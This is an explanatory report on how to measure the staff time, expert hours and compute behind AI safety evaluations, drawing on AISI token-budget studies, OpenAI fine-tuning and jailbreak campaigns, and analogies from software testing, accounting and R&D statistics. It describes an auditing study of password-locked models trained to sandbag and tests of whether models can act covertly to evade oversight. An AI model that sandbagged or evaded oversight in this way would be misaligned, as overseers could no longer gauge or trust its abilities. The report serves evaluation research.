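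Staff time can sometimes replace compute. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two programs, Codex and Terminus-2, that ran the same OpenAI models on a set of computer terminal tasks. The models scored much higher with Codex under the standard time limits, but most of the gap disappeared when they had up to 32 times as long. A team can therefore reach a similar score through better engineering or longer runs, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which the team used.

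### Cyber scores at different token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the security firm Irregular each ran private hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than evaluators typically allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

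AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At this rate, gaining another 5.4 points takes an extra 2 million tokens per attempt when the budget is 2 million, and an extra 50 million when it is 50 million. A small difference between two high-budget scores can therefore reflect a large difference in compute.

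The token budget also affects measures of capability that non-specialists use. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for the longest hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates this at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

Evaluators can have good reasons to choose the smaller budget. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress, so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, the best models would succeed too often for AISI to estimate a task length. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

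When AISI tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI's system card, it allowed 50 million tokens on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on cyber ranges. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. No model AISI tested had completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts with 100 million tokens each could use a billion tokens, but the range would still count as only one challenge.

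McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect in other subjects. They ran six models on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the program summarised earlier work when the text grew too long.

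The table compares the study's largest budget with the budget evaluators usually allow. Where the usual budget is a range, the table gives the upper end.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (programming) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
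| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large improved the score by less than half a point, so two companies could publish nearly the same result after using very different amounts of compute. The gains in programming were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks when the budget starts at 1 million tokens and rises to 10 million.

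Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether it was right, compared with 9 when it didn't. Hacking tests, where feedback comes naturally, therefore probably use more hidden compute than tests that ask a model to write an answer about biology. The study deliberately used simple methods, so a better program might have gained more from the same tokens.

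### One entry at 800 times the tokens

Suppose one company gives its model a single attempt at a hacking task, with a limit of 1 million tokens. Another company gives its model 16 attempts at the same task, with a limit of 50 million tokens each. The second company allows 800 million tokens in total, 800 times as many as the first. Each company reports one score under one heading, so a count of evaluations includes each test once.

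The larger test is plausible. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge when it tested GPT-5.5, and AISI has published hacking scores that average five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. But 800 is the ratio of the two tests' token limits. The ratio of tokens used may be smaller, because an attempt can end early once the model succeeds.

The difference also looks much smaller when measured in money. AISI put the average cost of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens at around $10, and the highest at under $60. At that average, 16 attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's set would cost about 71 × 16 × $10 = $11,360. A single attempt at each task with 1 million tokens would probably cost less than $100 in total.

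Suppose each company also spent 200 hours building the tasks and the program, at an invented rate of $100 an hour. They would then have spent about $20,100 and $31,400 in total. In the formula from the first section, the correction for the second company's greater effort per evaluation would be a factor of 800 if effort is measured in tokens allowed, but only 1.6 if it is measured in dollars.

Newer and larger models may cost more per token, and companies pay for every set of tasks they run. AISI expects total costs to grow because reliable estimates need many tasks and several repeats. Still, the calculation is a reason not to treat a large token ratio as an equally large ratio of total effort.

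Testers can also cut their compute without learning less. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. A company using such a tool might publish the same entries with similar precision while using much less compute.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning of its open-weight model

Giving a model more tokens can show only what it will do with its current weights. To learn what further training might add, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Anyone can download an open-weight model like gpt-oss and train it further, so OpenAI had to consider what a skilled attacker could turn it into, as well as what the released version would do.

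The researchers assumed an attacker with a strong technical team and a compute budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team built an extra dataset for that skill. For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a terminal and a browser.

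The training raised the biology scores substantially. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the team had built a dataset for that task.

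On professional-level hacking challenges, the model improved only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these challenges, so training it not to refuse gained nothing. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The team also tried training on another model's successful solutions, having the model choose the best of several next steps, and allowing more attempts. None of these added more than four points.

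The hacking work took a training set, a custom environment and several further experiments, and produced almost the same score as before. It was still worth doing, because it gave OpenAI better evidence that an attacker couldn't easily get much more out of the model. It takes only one sentence to state the conclusion reported in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that even robust fine-tuning did not bring the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

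The budget of a million dollars or more is for the imagined attacker. Wallace and colleagues give no total for the staff hours or compute OpenAI used in the study. They also warn that they may have missed some of the model's ability because their training sets were fairly small and their tools were simple.

### Testing the methods on models with hidden abilities

Testers normally cannot check whether they have brought out a model's full ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained some models to perform worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The researchers could then use the password to measure a model's full ability and compare it with what another team brought out without the password.

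The second team received five models, some of which had no hidden ability. It had 160 person-hours to study them by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It then had 80 more person-hours, when it could also train them.

Prompting was unreliable. Training on one correct example from a test restored full performance in every model with a hidden ability, but training on examples from different tests did not. The hours a team spends on elicitation are therefore a poor guide to how well it has succeeded, since a company could learn less from weeks of prompting than another did from an afternoon of the right kind of training.

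The limits of 160 and 80 hours work out at 48 hours per model, not counting the time the team spent preparing its methods beforehand. This is one of the few published figures for staff time in such work, but the organisers set it as a limit, and it doesn't show how long a developer would need for a new model.

There are reasons not to rely too much on the success of the single example. Taylor and colleagues note that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than abilities hidden in other ways. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) cautions that the result depends on how well the researchers locked the model and on the strength of the method. Training also raised the scores of some models with nothing hidden. Those models may have had more ability than the earlier tests showed, or they may have learned from the training.

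### What companies disclose about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index has a separate indicator for elicitation, based on how openly companies describe their methods. A company could therefore score well by clearly describing a small amount of work. The institute also praises Anthropic for "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and misalignment, but doesn't estimate how much work this took.

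According to the index's summaries, Anthropic made different choices about compute in two domains of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card. In its biological and chemical tests, it used tools, extended reasoning and helpful-only versions of the model. In its hacking tests, it turned off extended reasoning and used the default effort setting, though the model had a tool for thinking between steps.

OpenAI ran its hacking tests of GPT-5.5 on a version that refused fewer requests. It ran each capture-the-flag challenge and each cyber range 16 times, but each task in a public benchmark of software vulnerabilities only three times. It also used a large amount of compute on an open-ended search for weaknesses in widely used software.

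Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's AI research ability using a program written by METR, with very few changes. It left out two of the seven tasks because they required internet access. On hacking tests, Gemini did significantly worse in Deep Think, a mode in which it reasons for longer, so Google may have used more compute to get a lower score.

Safety precautions can also limit elicitation. Meta ran sensitive chemical and biological tests of its Muse Spark model on isolated computers without external tools, and treated the results as a lower bound on the model's ability. Those tools might have shown more of its ability, but would have made the tests harder to contain. The index's summary of xAI's tests of Grok 4.1 mentions no tools, extra attempts or helpful-only version.

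The index's summary of hacking tests gives token limits only for AISI's tests of GPT-5.5. Readers can see how many attempts OpenAI made in its own tests but can't calculate how many tokens those attempts used. AISI recommends that evaluators publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. It says some organisations do this, but the practice is not yet consistent.

Appendix 3.2 of the EU's voluntary code of practice covers elicitation. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model, which may include extra compute, better tools and fine-tuning. The state of the art depends on what other testers can do, so a company might meet the requirement one year and fall short the next with the same amount of work. The code also calls for reproducible evaluations, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its summary of Appendix 3.1. A company would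 find it hard to make a test reproducible without recording the token budget and tools, but it could keep those records private.

### Whether elicitation hides more misuse effort

Leaving out elicitation arguably makes misuse testing look smaller than it is. Misuse tests mostly measure capability, and a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability has to get the best performance it can from the model. All the steps described above can help. In a propensity evaluation, by contrast, testers often want the version people will use, with ordinary settings. Training the model on the test would change the behaviour they want to measure.

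The published experiments fit this argument. OpenAI's fine-tuning study covered biology and hacking, and AISI's largest token budgets were for hacking. The effect may vary within misuse testing, though. Wallace and colleagues found no improvement on a multiple-choice biology test when they took the most common answer from many attempts, so a developer has less reason to run extra attempts on such a test.

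Some misalignment tests also measure capability. Google gave Gemini 3.1 Pro four tests of whether it could act without people noticing and 11 of whether it understood its own situation. For these tests, Google used a program that helped the model plan and reflect. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could take harmful actions covertly. If a model fails such a test only because the program it runs in is poor, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model can't evade oversight. These tests therefore need as much elicitation as a test of hacking.

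Propensity evaluations also involve work that doesn't show up in the score. The scenarios have to be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reran real internal coding tasks with a simulator in place of the original tools. Before it could get any results, it had to build the simulator and check it against the original runs. The Future of Life Institute lists all of this as one evaluation.

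Propensity tests can also take a lot of compute when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs on average, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers who report zero incidents may therefore have used a lot of compute or very little, and readers can't tell which without the number of runs.

Someone may then have to read the transcripts, since a score can't always show whether a model meant to deceive or just made a mistake. If each transcript takes ten minutes, reading 1,000 of them would take about 167 hours and cost $16,700 at the earlier rate of $100 an hour, more than the $11,360 of compute in the large hacking test. Developers can reduce this cost by having AI models read most of the transcripts, but people still need to check the models' judgments.

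Capability tests need this work too. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how AISI increasingly reads transcripts alongside its task results, partly to catch problems that would undermine its claims about a model's ability. Google checked for deliberate underperformance in every risk domain, and its staff read transcripts from both the AI research tests and the misalignment tests. It would therefore be wrong to count all transcript reading as misalignment testing.

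None of these studies or company documents measures the hidden work in both domains in the same unit. AISI gives dollars per run for hacking, Taylor and colleagues give person-hours for a research exercise, and OpenAI's dollar figure for fine-tuning is an assumption about attackers. The evidence on compute suggests that counts understate misuse testing more, at least for hacking, where large budgets clearly change the results. There is no comparable evidence on staff time, and building scenarios and reading transcripts could plausibly take more work than improving prompts and tools. Staff time can cost more than tokens, so even if misuse testing uses more hidden compute, it may not involve more hidden effort overall.

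## What other fields learned from counting pages, tests and hours

AI developers rarely publish the hours and money they spend on testing, so outsiders can't check whether a count of evaluations or pages is a good guide to either. Other fields have better data. Software engineers can count a program's tests and also measure how many faults those tests catch. Accounting researchers can compare the length of thousands of company reports before and after changes in the law. Statistical offices ask organisations how much time and money they spend on research.

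### Counting tests in software

Programmers check software with collections of automated tests called test suites. They often judge a suite by its coverage, the share of the program's code that runs during the tests. Higher coverage might help a suite catch more faults, because it can't catch a fault in code it never runs. But larger suites usually have higher coverage, and they may catch more faults simply because they contain more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size.

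Inozemtseva and Holmes took five open-source Java programs, the largest with about 724,000 lines of code. Each program's developers had written between 628 and 7,947 tests for it. From each program's tests, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on, with 1,000 suites of each size, for 31,000 in all. They created faults with a tool that makes one small change to the code, such as reversing a condition or deleting a command. Each altered program is called a mutant. A suite's score was the share of mutants on which at least one of its tests failed, excluding mutants that the full set of tests had missed.

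The number of tests correlated strongly with this score, at roughly 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Coverage correlated with it at 0.79 to 0.95, but that correlation always fell when Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, typically to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suites.

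The strong result for the number of tests probably owes a lot to the study's design, so it may not carry over to counts of AI evaluations. Suites drawn at random from one pool have a similar mix of tests, so a suite of 300 takes about three times as much work as a suite of 100. This amounts to holding c, the effort per evaluation, constant in the first section's formula. The evaluations in a system card aren't a random sample from one pool, and a card can list a laboratory trial next to a set of multiple-choice questions.

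The study also compared counts with faults caught, which measure effectiveness rather than effort. Effectiveness may not rise in proportion to effort, even when every test takes the same work. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for one real fault that 23 of 6,068 available tests could detect. A random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23. By the same calculation, a random fifth has a chance of about 99%. Doubling the number of tests doubles the work but raises the chance of detecting the fault by only about eight percentage points.

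Holmes also co-wrote this later paper, which disputes holding suite size constant. Chen and colleagues argue that coverage and size rise together so closely that fixing one is bound to weaken the apparent effect of the other. They also object that random suites are unrealistic, since programmers write tests to try out a feature or expose a defect, not to reach a certain number. Their statistical objection is that a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a suite catches one particular fault, can't reach 1. If 90% of suites catch the fault, the highest possible correlation is about 0.58. This matters less for the 2014 study, which scored suites on thousands of mutants at once.

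Chen and colleagues then used 231 real faults to compare random test suites with suites of the same size chosen for coverage. They built the coverage suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it increased coverage. These suites were more likely to catch the fault. Coverage therefore does seem to have some value beyond the number of tests, and the 2014 result is only weak evidence that it has none.

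Chen and colleagues write that a programmer can merge several tests into one, or split one into many, without changing how much work they take to write or how long they take to run. They also cite an earlier study in which programmers who wanted to expose a defect were as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one. An AI company that improves an old evaluation likewise adds nothing to its count, however long the improvement takes.

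Chen and colleagues recommend measuring directly how long tests take to run, and comparing programs that write tests by giving each the same budget. AI developers could do the same with GPU hours or tokens. But Chen and colleagues limit the advice on running time to tests that need no human judgement, so it would not cover the work of experts who grade answers about pathogens or staff who read transcripts.

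In their 2014 study, Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured coverage in three ways, from a simple count of executed lines to a much stricter measure related to one that US aviation rules require for critical software. The three agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9, but all became much less informative when the study controlled for the size of the test suite. Two measures can agree because they share a flaw. If a company's page counts and entry counts both favour misalignment, for example, that may only mean it describes misalignment work in more detail and under more headings.

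### Counting words in annual reports

Public companies in the United States file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied 75,991 of these reports from 10,452 companies. Their median length grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013.

Dyer and colleagues found that companies wrote longer reports if they were larger, had more lines of business or had losses. The upward trend in length remained after they adjusted for these differences, and also when they followed a constant set of companies. This suggests that reports didn't grow longer only because companies became larger and more complicated and so had more to report.

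They then used a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together and treats each group as a topic. It sorted the text into 150 topics and estimated how many words each report spent on each one. Three topics grew far more than the rest:

| Topic | Growth in median length (words) | Related change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value (estimating what assets are worth) | 4,317 | An accounting standard that took effect in 2007–2008 |
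| Internal controls (checks against error and fraud) | 2,216 | Certification required from 2004–2005 |
| Risk factors | 2,093 | A separate section required from 2005 |

The next fastest-growing topic, customer accounts, gained 590 words. The timing also suggests that the rules caused the growth. Companies wrote almost nothing on fair value before 2007, and the text on all three topics jumped when the new requirements arrived. In 16,038 reports from companies outside the United States, which did not have to follow the SEC's rules, Dyer and colleagues found almost no text on internal controls or risk factors and no increase over time. Fair value text did grow in those reports, but a similar international standard had appeared at about the same time.

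Dyer and colleagues conclude that the three topics account for virtually all of the growth. That is hard to reconcile with their figures, because the three gains add up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. Medians don't add up as totals do, which may explain some of the gap. For example, a topic that fills ten pages in a third of reports and is missing from the rest has a median of zero, so it could lengthen many reports without appearing in the table. It is safer to say that the new rules caused the largest increases that most companies shared. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, also advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in the study.

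Much of the text was standard wording. In the median report, 29% of the words were in sentences with a boilerplate phrase, meaning four words in a row that were extremely common across companies that year. About two-thirds were in sentences that repeated eight or more words in a row from the same company's previous report. For text on internal controls, the figures were 87% and 90%. Counting whole sentences exaggerates the copying, because a long sentence with one stock phrase may otherwise be new. Even so, boilerplate made up a growing share of the reports, as boilerplate words roughly tripled over the period while total length roughly doubled.

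The text on internal controls also shrank once, from a median of about 3,900 words in 2006 to about 2,100 after a new auditing standard let auditors issue one combined report instead of two. The standard made other changes, so the auditors' work may have changed too, but a reader who measured effort by length would conclude that companies had cut their work on internal controls by almost half. An AI company's card could shrink in the same way if the company merged two chapters.

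Length was still related to substance. Companies with weak internal controls wrote more about them, and companies with riskier shares wrote more about risk. But Dyer and colleagues also found that the new text grew among companies for which the requirements were probably less relevant, and that these companies often used boilerplate. They did not measure the hours spent on internal controls or on valuing assets, so the study can show that rules lengthen reports, but not how closely a report's length matches the effort behind it.

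AI developers now face reporting rules of their own, such as California's SB 53, and the study is a good reason to expect longer safety documents whether or not testing increases. It also suggests a way to improve page counts. A reader could compare each system card with the company's previous one, mark every run of eight words that appears in both, and count only the remaining text. This would remove standard descriptions of policies and methods, but also descriptions of tests that the company had run again on the new model. Those tests may have taken many hours, so the count would measure new writing better than it measured work.

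The statistical method is harder to apply to system cards. Dyer and colleagues studied thousands of companies that wrote under the same legal headings every year. Only a few companies publish long system cards, and they choose most of their own headings, so a change in one company's habits could look like an industry-wide trend.

### Measuring research by hours and money

Statisticians can measure research and development (R&D) effort by the money and people that go into it, so they don't have to infer it from the number of papers or patents. In 1963, experts from the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, met in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to survey research. The current version of their guidelines, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), is a standard for R&D statistics worldwide. It covers how to measure spending and personnel, and leaves patents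 and innovation to companion manuals. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, also publishes R&D figures as expenditure and personnel.

Counting people is difficult because many of them do research for only part of their time. The OECD therefore distinguishes the headcount, which is the number of people involved, from full-time equivalents. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE*, a definition from the UN's trade and development body, gives the calculation:

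**FTE = hours spent on R&D in a period ÷ hours conventionally worked in that period**

The same calculation works for AI testing, with hours of testing in place of hours of R&D. As an invented example, suppose a full working year is 1,800 hours and three people do some testing for an AI company.

| | Misuse testing (hours) | Misalignment testing (hours) | Other work (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 900 | 900 | 0 |
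| Researcher | 360 | 1,080 | 360 |
| Outside biologist | 450 | 0 | 1,350 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,980 | 1,710 |
| FTE | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Headcount | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Misuse testing is larger by headcount, with three people to two, but misalignment testing is larger by FTE. The headcounts add up to seven, though only three people are involved, because the engineer and the biologist each appear twice and the researcher three times. The FTEs add up to exactly three because each hour counts toward only one activity, so dividing people's time avoids the double counting that comes from listing them under every activity they take part in.

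Some hours serve both kinds of testing. Suppose the engineer spent 600 of the 1,800 hours on software that runs every test, and the table splits those hours equally. Assigning all 600 to misuse would give 1.12 FTE for misuse and 0.93 for misalignment, which reverses the order. Assigning them all to misalignment would give 0.78 for misuse and 1.27 for misalignment. Neither choice is wrong in itself, so a company that published FTEs would need to state its rule or report shared work in a separate column.

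The OECD has faced a similar problem, because research projects often use software that also serves other purposes. Under its *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft addition to the manual, organisations should check that the whole project is R&D, then that the software work is necessary for it, and finally how much of that work is strictly for the project. They should subtract the rest and keep records that separate R&D from other activities. An AI company could apply the same steps to a simulated computer network that it uses both to test a model's hacking skills and to train the model, and count only the part of the cost that belongs to testing.

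Double counting can also happen between organisations. If a developer pays a security firm to attack its model, the developer records the payment and the firm records the hours. Adding the developer's spending to the value of the firm's work would count the same testing twice. The OECD treats performing research and funding it as separate questions, and has guidance on reconciling the two. A total for the model should add up the work of everyone who tested it, while a total for the developer should count its own staff and computing plus what it paid others.

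FTEs leave out computing, which can be a large part of AI testing, so the measure of spending is needed too. The OECD manual's glossary defines current R&D spending as labour costs plus other current costs, and it counts outside personnel under other current costs. Rented computing would presumably go there too. Because total spending already includes salaries, converting the FTEs into dollars and adding them to it would count salaries twice.

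In an FTE count, an hour of a virologist's time also has the same weight as an hour of a junior engineer's. To apply the method to AI, companies would first have to agree on what counts as testing, whereas research statisticians have been refining their definitions for more than 50 years. The method depends on people recording their hours as they work. If the three people in the example instead estimated at the end of the year how they had divided their time, their errors could easily be larger than the difference between 0.95 and 1.10.

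## Staff time, expert hours and compute as measures

AI companies could report what goes into their testing, which is how statisticians measure research. The main inputs are staff time, outside experts' time and compute, and each reflects work that the other two don't. Companies publish little about any of them, and the figures they do publish are hard to compare.

### Staff time

Much of what staff do, such as reading transcripts, doesn't appear in a list of evaluations. In OpenAI's testing, ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, scored lower than o3 on SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy. Staff checked results by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible faults in the marking guide, such as places where Wikipedia may be wrong. That investigation took staff time and probably very little compute, but SimpleQA still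 counts as one entry in the list.

In the company survey for its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked about teams that work mainly on technical AI safety research, including tests of dangerous capabilities, alignment evaluations, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). It asked for each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. It told companies to count each person once, under their main team.

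| Company | Teams named | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | A "Safety Center" | "10+" |
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects, under the heads of safety systems and alignment | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| Meta | A team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and an AI security team | Not given |

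Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank.

Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it is a poor measure of testing. The company described the Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, which includes preventing jailbreaks, building classifiers that detect harmful text, and controlling the live service. People who build safeguards presumably test them too, but the figure doesn't show how much of their time they spend testing, and it has no upper limit.

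Counting teams instead of people has the same problem as counting headings. OpenAI's list has "Dangerous capability evaluations" and "Preparedness", which probably do much of the misuse testing. It also has "Alignment evaluations", "Faithfulness & anti-scheming", "Automating Alignment" and several others that focus more on misalignment. A reader could count two or three times as many teams for misalignment as for misuse, but one team could have 30 people and another three.

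Counting each person once, under their main team, is practical because a company can answer from its organisation chart and nobody appears twice. But it hides how people split their time between domains. Suppose a company has ten people in a cyber team and six in an alignment team. The cyber team spends 40% of its time testing whether the model would sabotage its users' systems, which is misalignment testing. Counting by main team gives ten people on misuse and six on misalignment, whereas dividing their time by task, as full-time equivalents normally do, gives six on misuse and ten on misalignment.

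The institute's question covers research as well as testing. An interpretability researcher could spend a year on a method that nobody has yet used to test a released model. A company's count of safety researchers would include this researcher but omit engineers elsewhere in the company who keep the testing software running, and staff from other teams who join a red-teaming exercise.

Even an exact number of testers would not show how much effort went into testing one model. Twenty people working 1,800 hours each provide 36,000 hours a year, but those hours may be split between models. OpenAI published its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart, so the same people were probably working on both for part of that time. A single release can also contain several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between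 them. Time spent attacking the whole product tests all three at once.

Companies could solve most of these problems by asking testers to record their hours by model and domain. Lawyers and consultants already do this for their clients. Researchers may resent it, and companies would still need a rule for recording shared work, but a rough weekly record would be far more informative than a list of team names.

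### Outside experts' time

Developers hire outside experts for knowledge their own staff lack, or for a fresh attempt at breaking the model. This work can be expensive, and it often concerns weapons or hacking. A measure based only on staff time therefore tends to understate misuse testing.

Published figures rarely include the total hours spent on testing. OpenAI reportedly gave 16 researchers with doctorates 40 hours to test ChatGPT agent, and they found seven universal exploits. The 40 hours could be per researcher, for a total of up to 640, or shared among all 16, for an average of 2.5 each.

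Other figures count people or organisations. Anthropic used nine biology experts and two chemistry experts for Claude Opus 4.7, but those eleven people could have worked for an afternoon or for a month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but they were reporting on real uses of the model, and only some of their feedback may have concerned safety.

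For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private organisations search for universal jailbreaks for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. It published the system card on 9 July, 36 days later. If each organisation had one person working 40 hours a week for five weeks, the total would be 4 × 5 × 40 = 800 hours. With ten people each, it would be 8,000. The number of organisations and the dates therefore leave the effort uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

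Those organisations also used a mixture of human experts and automated methods, so hours alone would not describe all their work. OpenAI adds that many of the testers had worked on earlier launches and built up knowledge and techniques over time. An experienced team may find in a week what would take a new team a month. The experienced team's hours on GPT-5.6 would accurately measure its effort on that model but leave out the earlier practice that made the work faster.

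None of these figures compares experts' hours on misuse with their hours on misalignment. The figure for GPT-5.6's jailbreak testing comes closest to covering a single domain, because the testers looked for ways to get help with cyber attacks and biological weapons. Comparing that work with misalignment testing would require the hours for both.

Some experts spend their time taking tests rather than writing or marking them. METR asked skilled people to attempt its HCAST software tasks so that it could compare models with them. The time people need is called a human baseline. METR uses these baselines to express a model's ability as a length of task, so a model with a time horizon of 16 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The model may have finished those tasks in minutes, and METR's staff may have spent far more or less than 16 hours on the evaluation.

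A human baseline, like other work done to build an evaluation, can serve many models. Suppose three people each spend eight hours on a task that ten companies then use. If each company reported all 24 hours, the reports would add up to 240 hours, although people worked only 24. A person who gives up after six hours has still done six hours of work, even if the tester can't use the attempt to estimate how long the task takes.

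The Future of Life Institute also asked companies about the access they gave to outside testers. At least two companies said the longest period of continuous access was more than two weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said testers had higher usage limits than ordinary customers. The length of access and the usage limits capped how much testing outsiders could do before release, but the companies' answers don't show how much they did.

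A developer may not have a full record of outside testers' work. Google DeepMind said it does not log or keep their prompts or the model's responses during pre-release testing, to protect the testers' methods. Testers share some prompts and responses with the company by agreement. OpenAI said testers can ask it not to retain their data, where that is technically possible. A developer could count tokens without keeping the text, but it would have to ask the testers how many hours they worked.

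### Compute in tokens, chip hours and dollars

Compute should be easier to measure than people's time because computers record their own use, but there are several ways to count it.

Tokens are easy to count, and the counts are roughly comparable across tests of the same model. They are less useful for comparing different models, because a large model needs more computation per token than a small one. GPT-5.6, for example, comes in three versions, of which Luna is the cheapest and Sol the most capable. A billion tokens from Luna presumably take much less computation than a billion from Sol.

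Accelerator hours measure how long the chips were running. They reflect the difference between large and small models and also cover training, which token counts measure poorly. But chips differ in speed. OpenAI reports its automated search for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks in "A100e" hours, which means it converted the time into hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. If a newer chip is four times as fast as an A100, one hour on it counts as four. But the newer chip might be four times as fast at one kind of calculation and only twice as fast at another, so the result depends partly on how the company does the conversion.

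Spending can be compared across different chips and models, and it can include salaries and fees. But a company that owns its chips has no rental bill to report. It could use the cost of the electricity and equipment, the price of renting similar chips, or the price its customers pay per token, and these methods could give very different figures.

OpenAI's figure of over 700,000 GPU hours, equal to about 80 A100s running day and night for a year, measures the amount of compute but not how it was used or what it found. OpenAI used the time on several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its attacks by trial and error. With blocking switched off, the model scored 83.0% on a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak OpenAI found, compared with 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded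 10.0% of the time in OpenAI's first internal campaign and 0% after the company strengthened the safeguards.

The total is not broken down by method or between biology and hacking, and it does not separate the search before the safeguards changed from any search afterwards. The figure is clearly for misuse testing, but without matching figures for misalignment tests, readers can infer little from it about misuse testing's share of the whole.

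In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest internal attackers. A round has no fixed size. If the new attackers use more reasoning or try more approaches, one round against Astra could use more compute than several against an earlier model. OpenAI also checked that Astra resisted jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Rerunning a known attack probably takes much less compute than finding it did, so a long list of attacks can represent very little new compute.

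#### What falling prices do to comparisons

The price of compute tends to fall, which makes spending a misleading measure of change over time. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 in one year, $1 in the next and $0.50 in the year after. Company A spends the same amount every year, so by the third year it can buy four times as many tokens as in the first. Company B runs the same tests every year, and its spending falls by three-quarters over the same period even though it does just as much testing.

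| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Company A's spending | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Company A's tokens | 50 billion | 100 billion | 200 billion |
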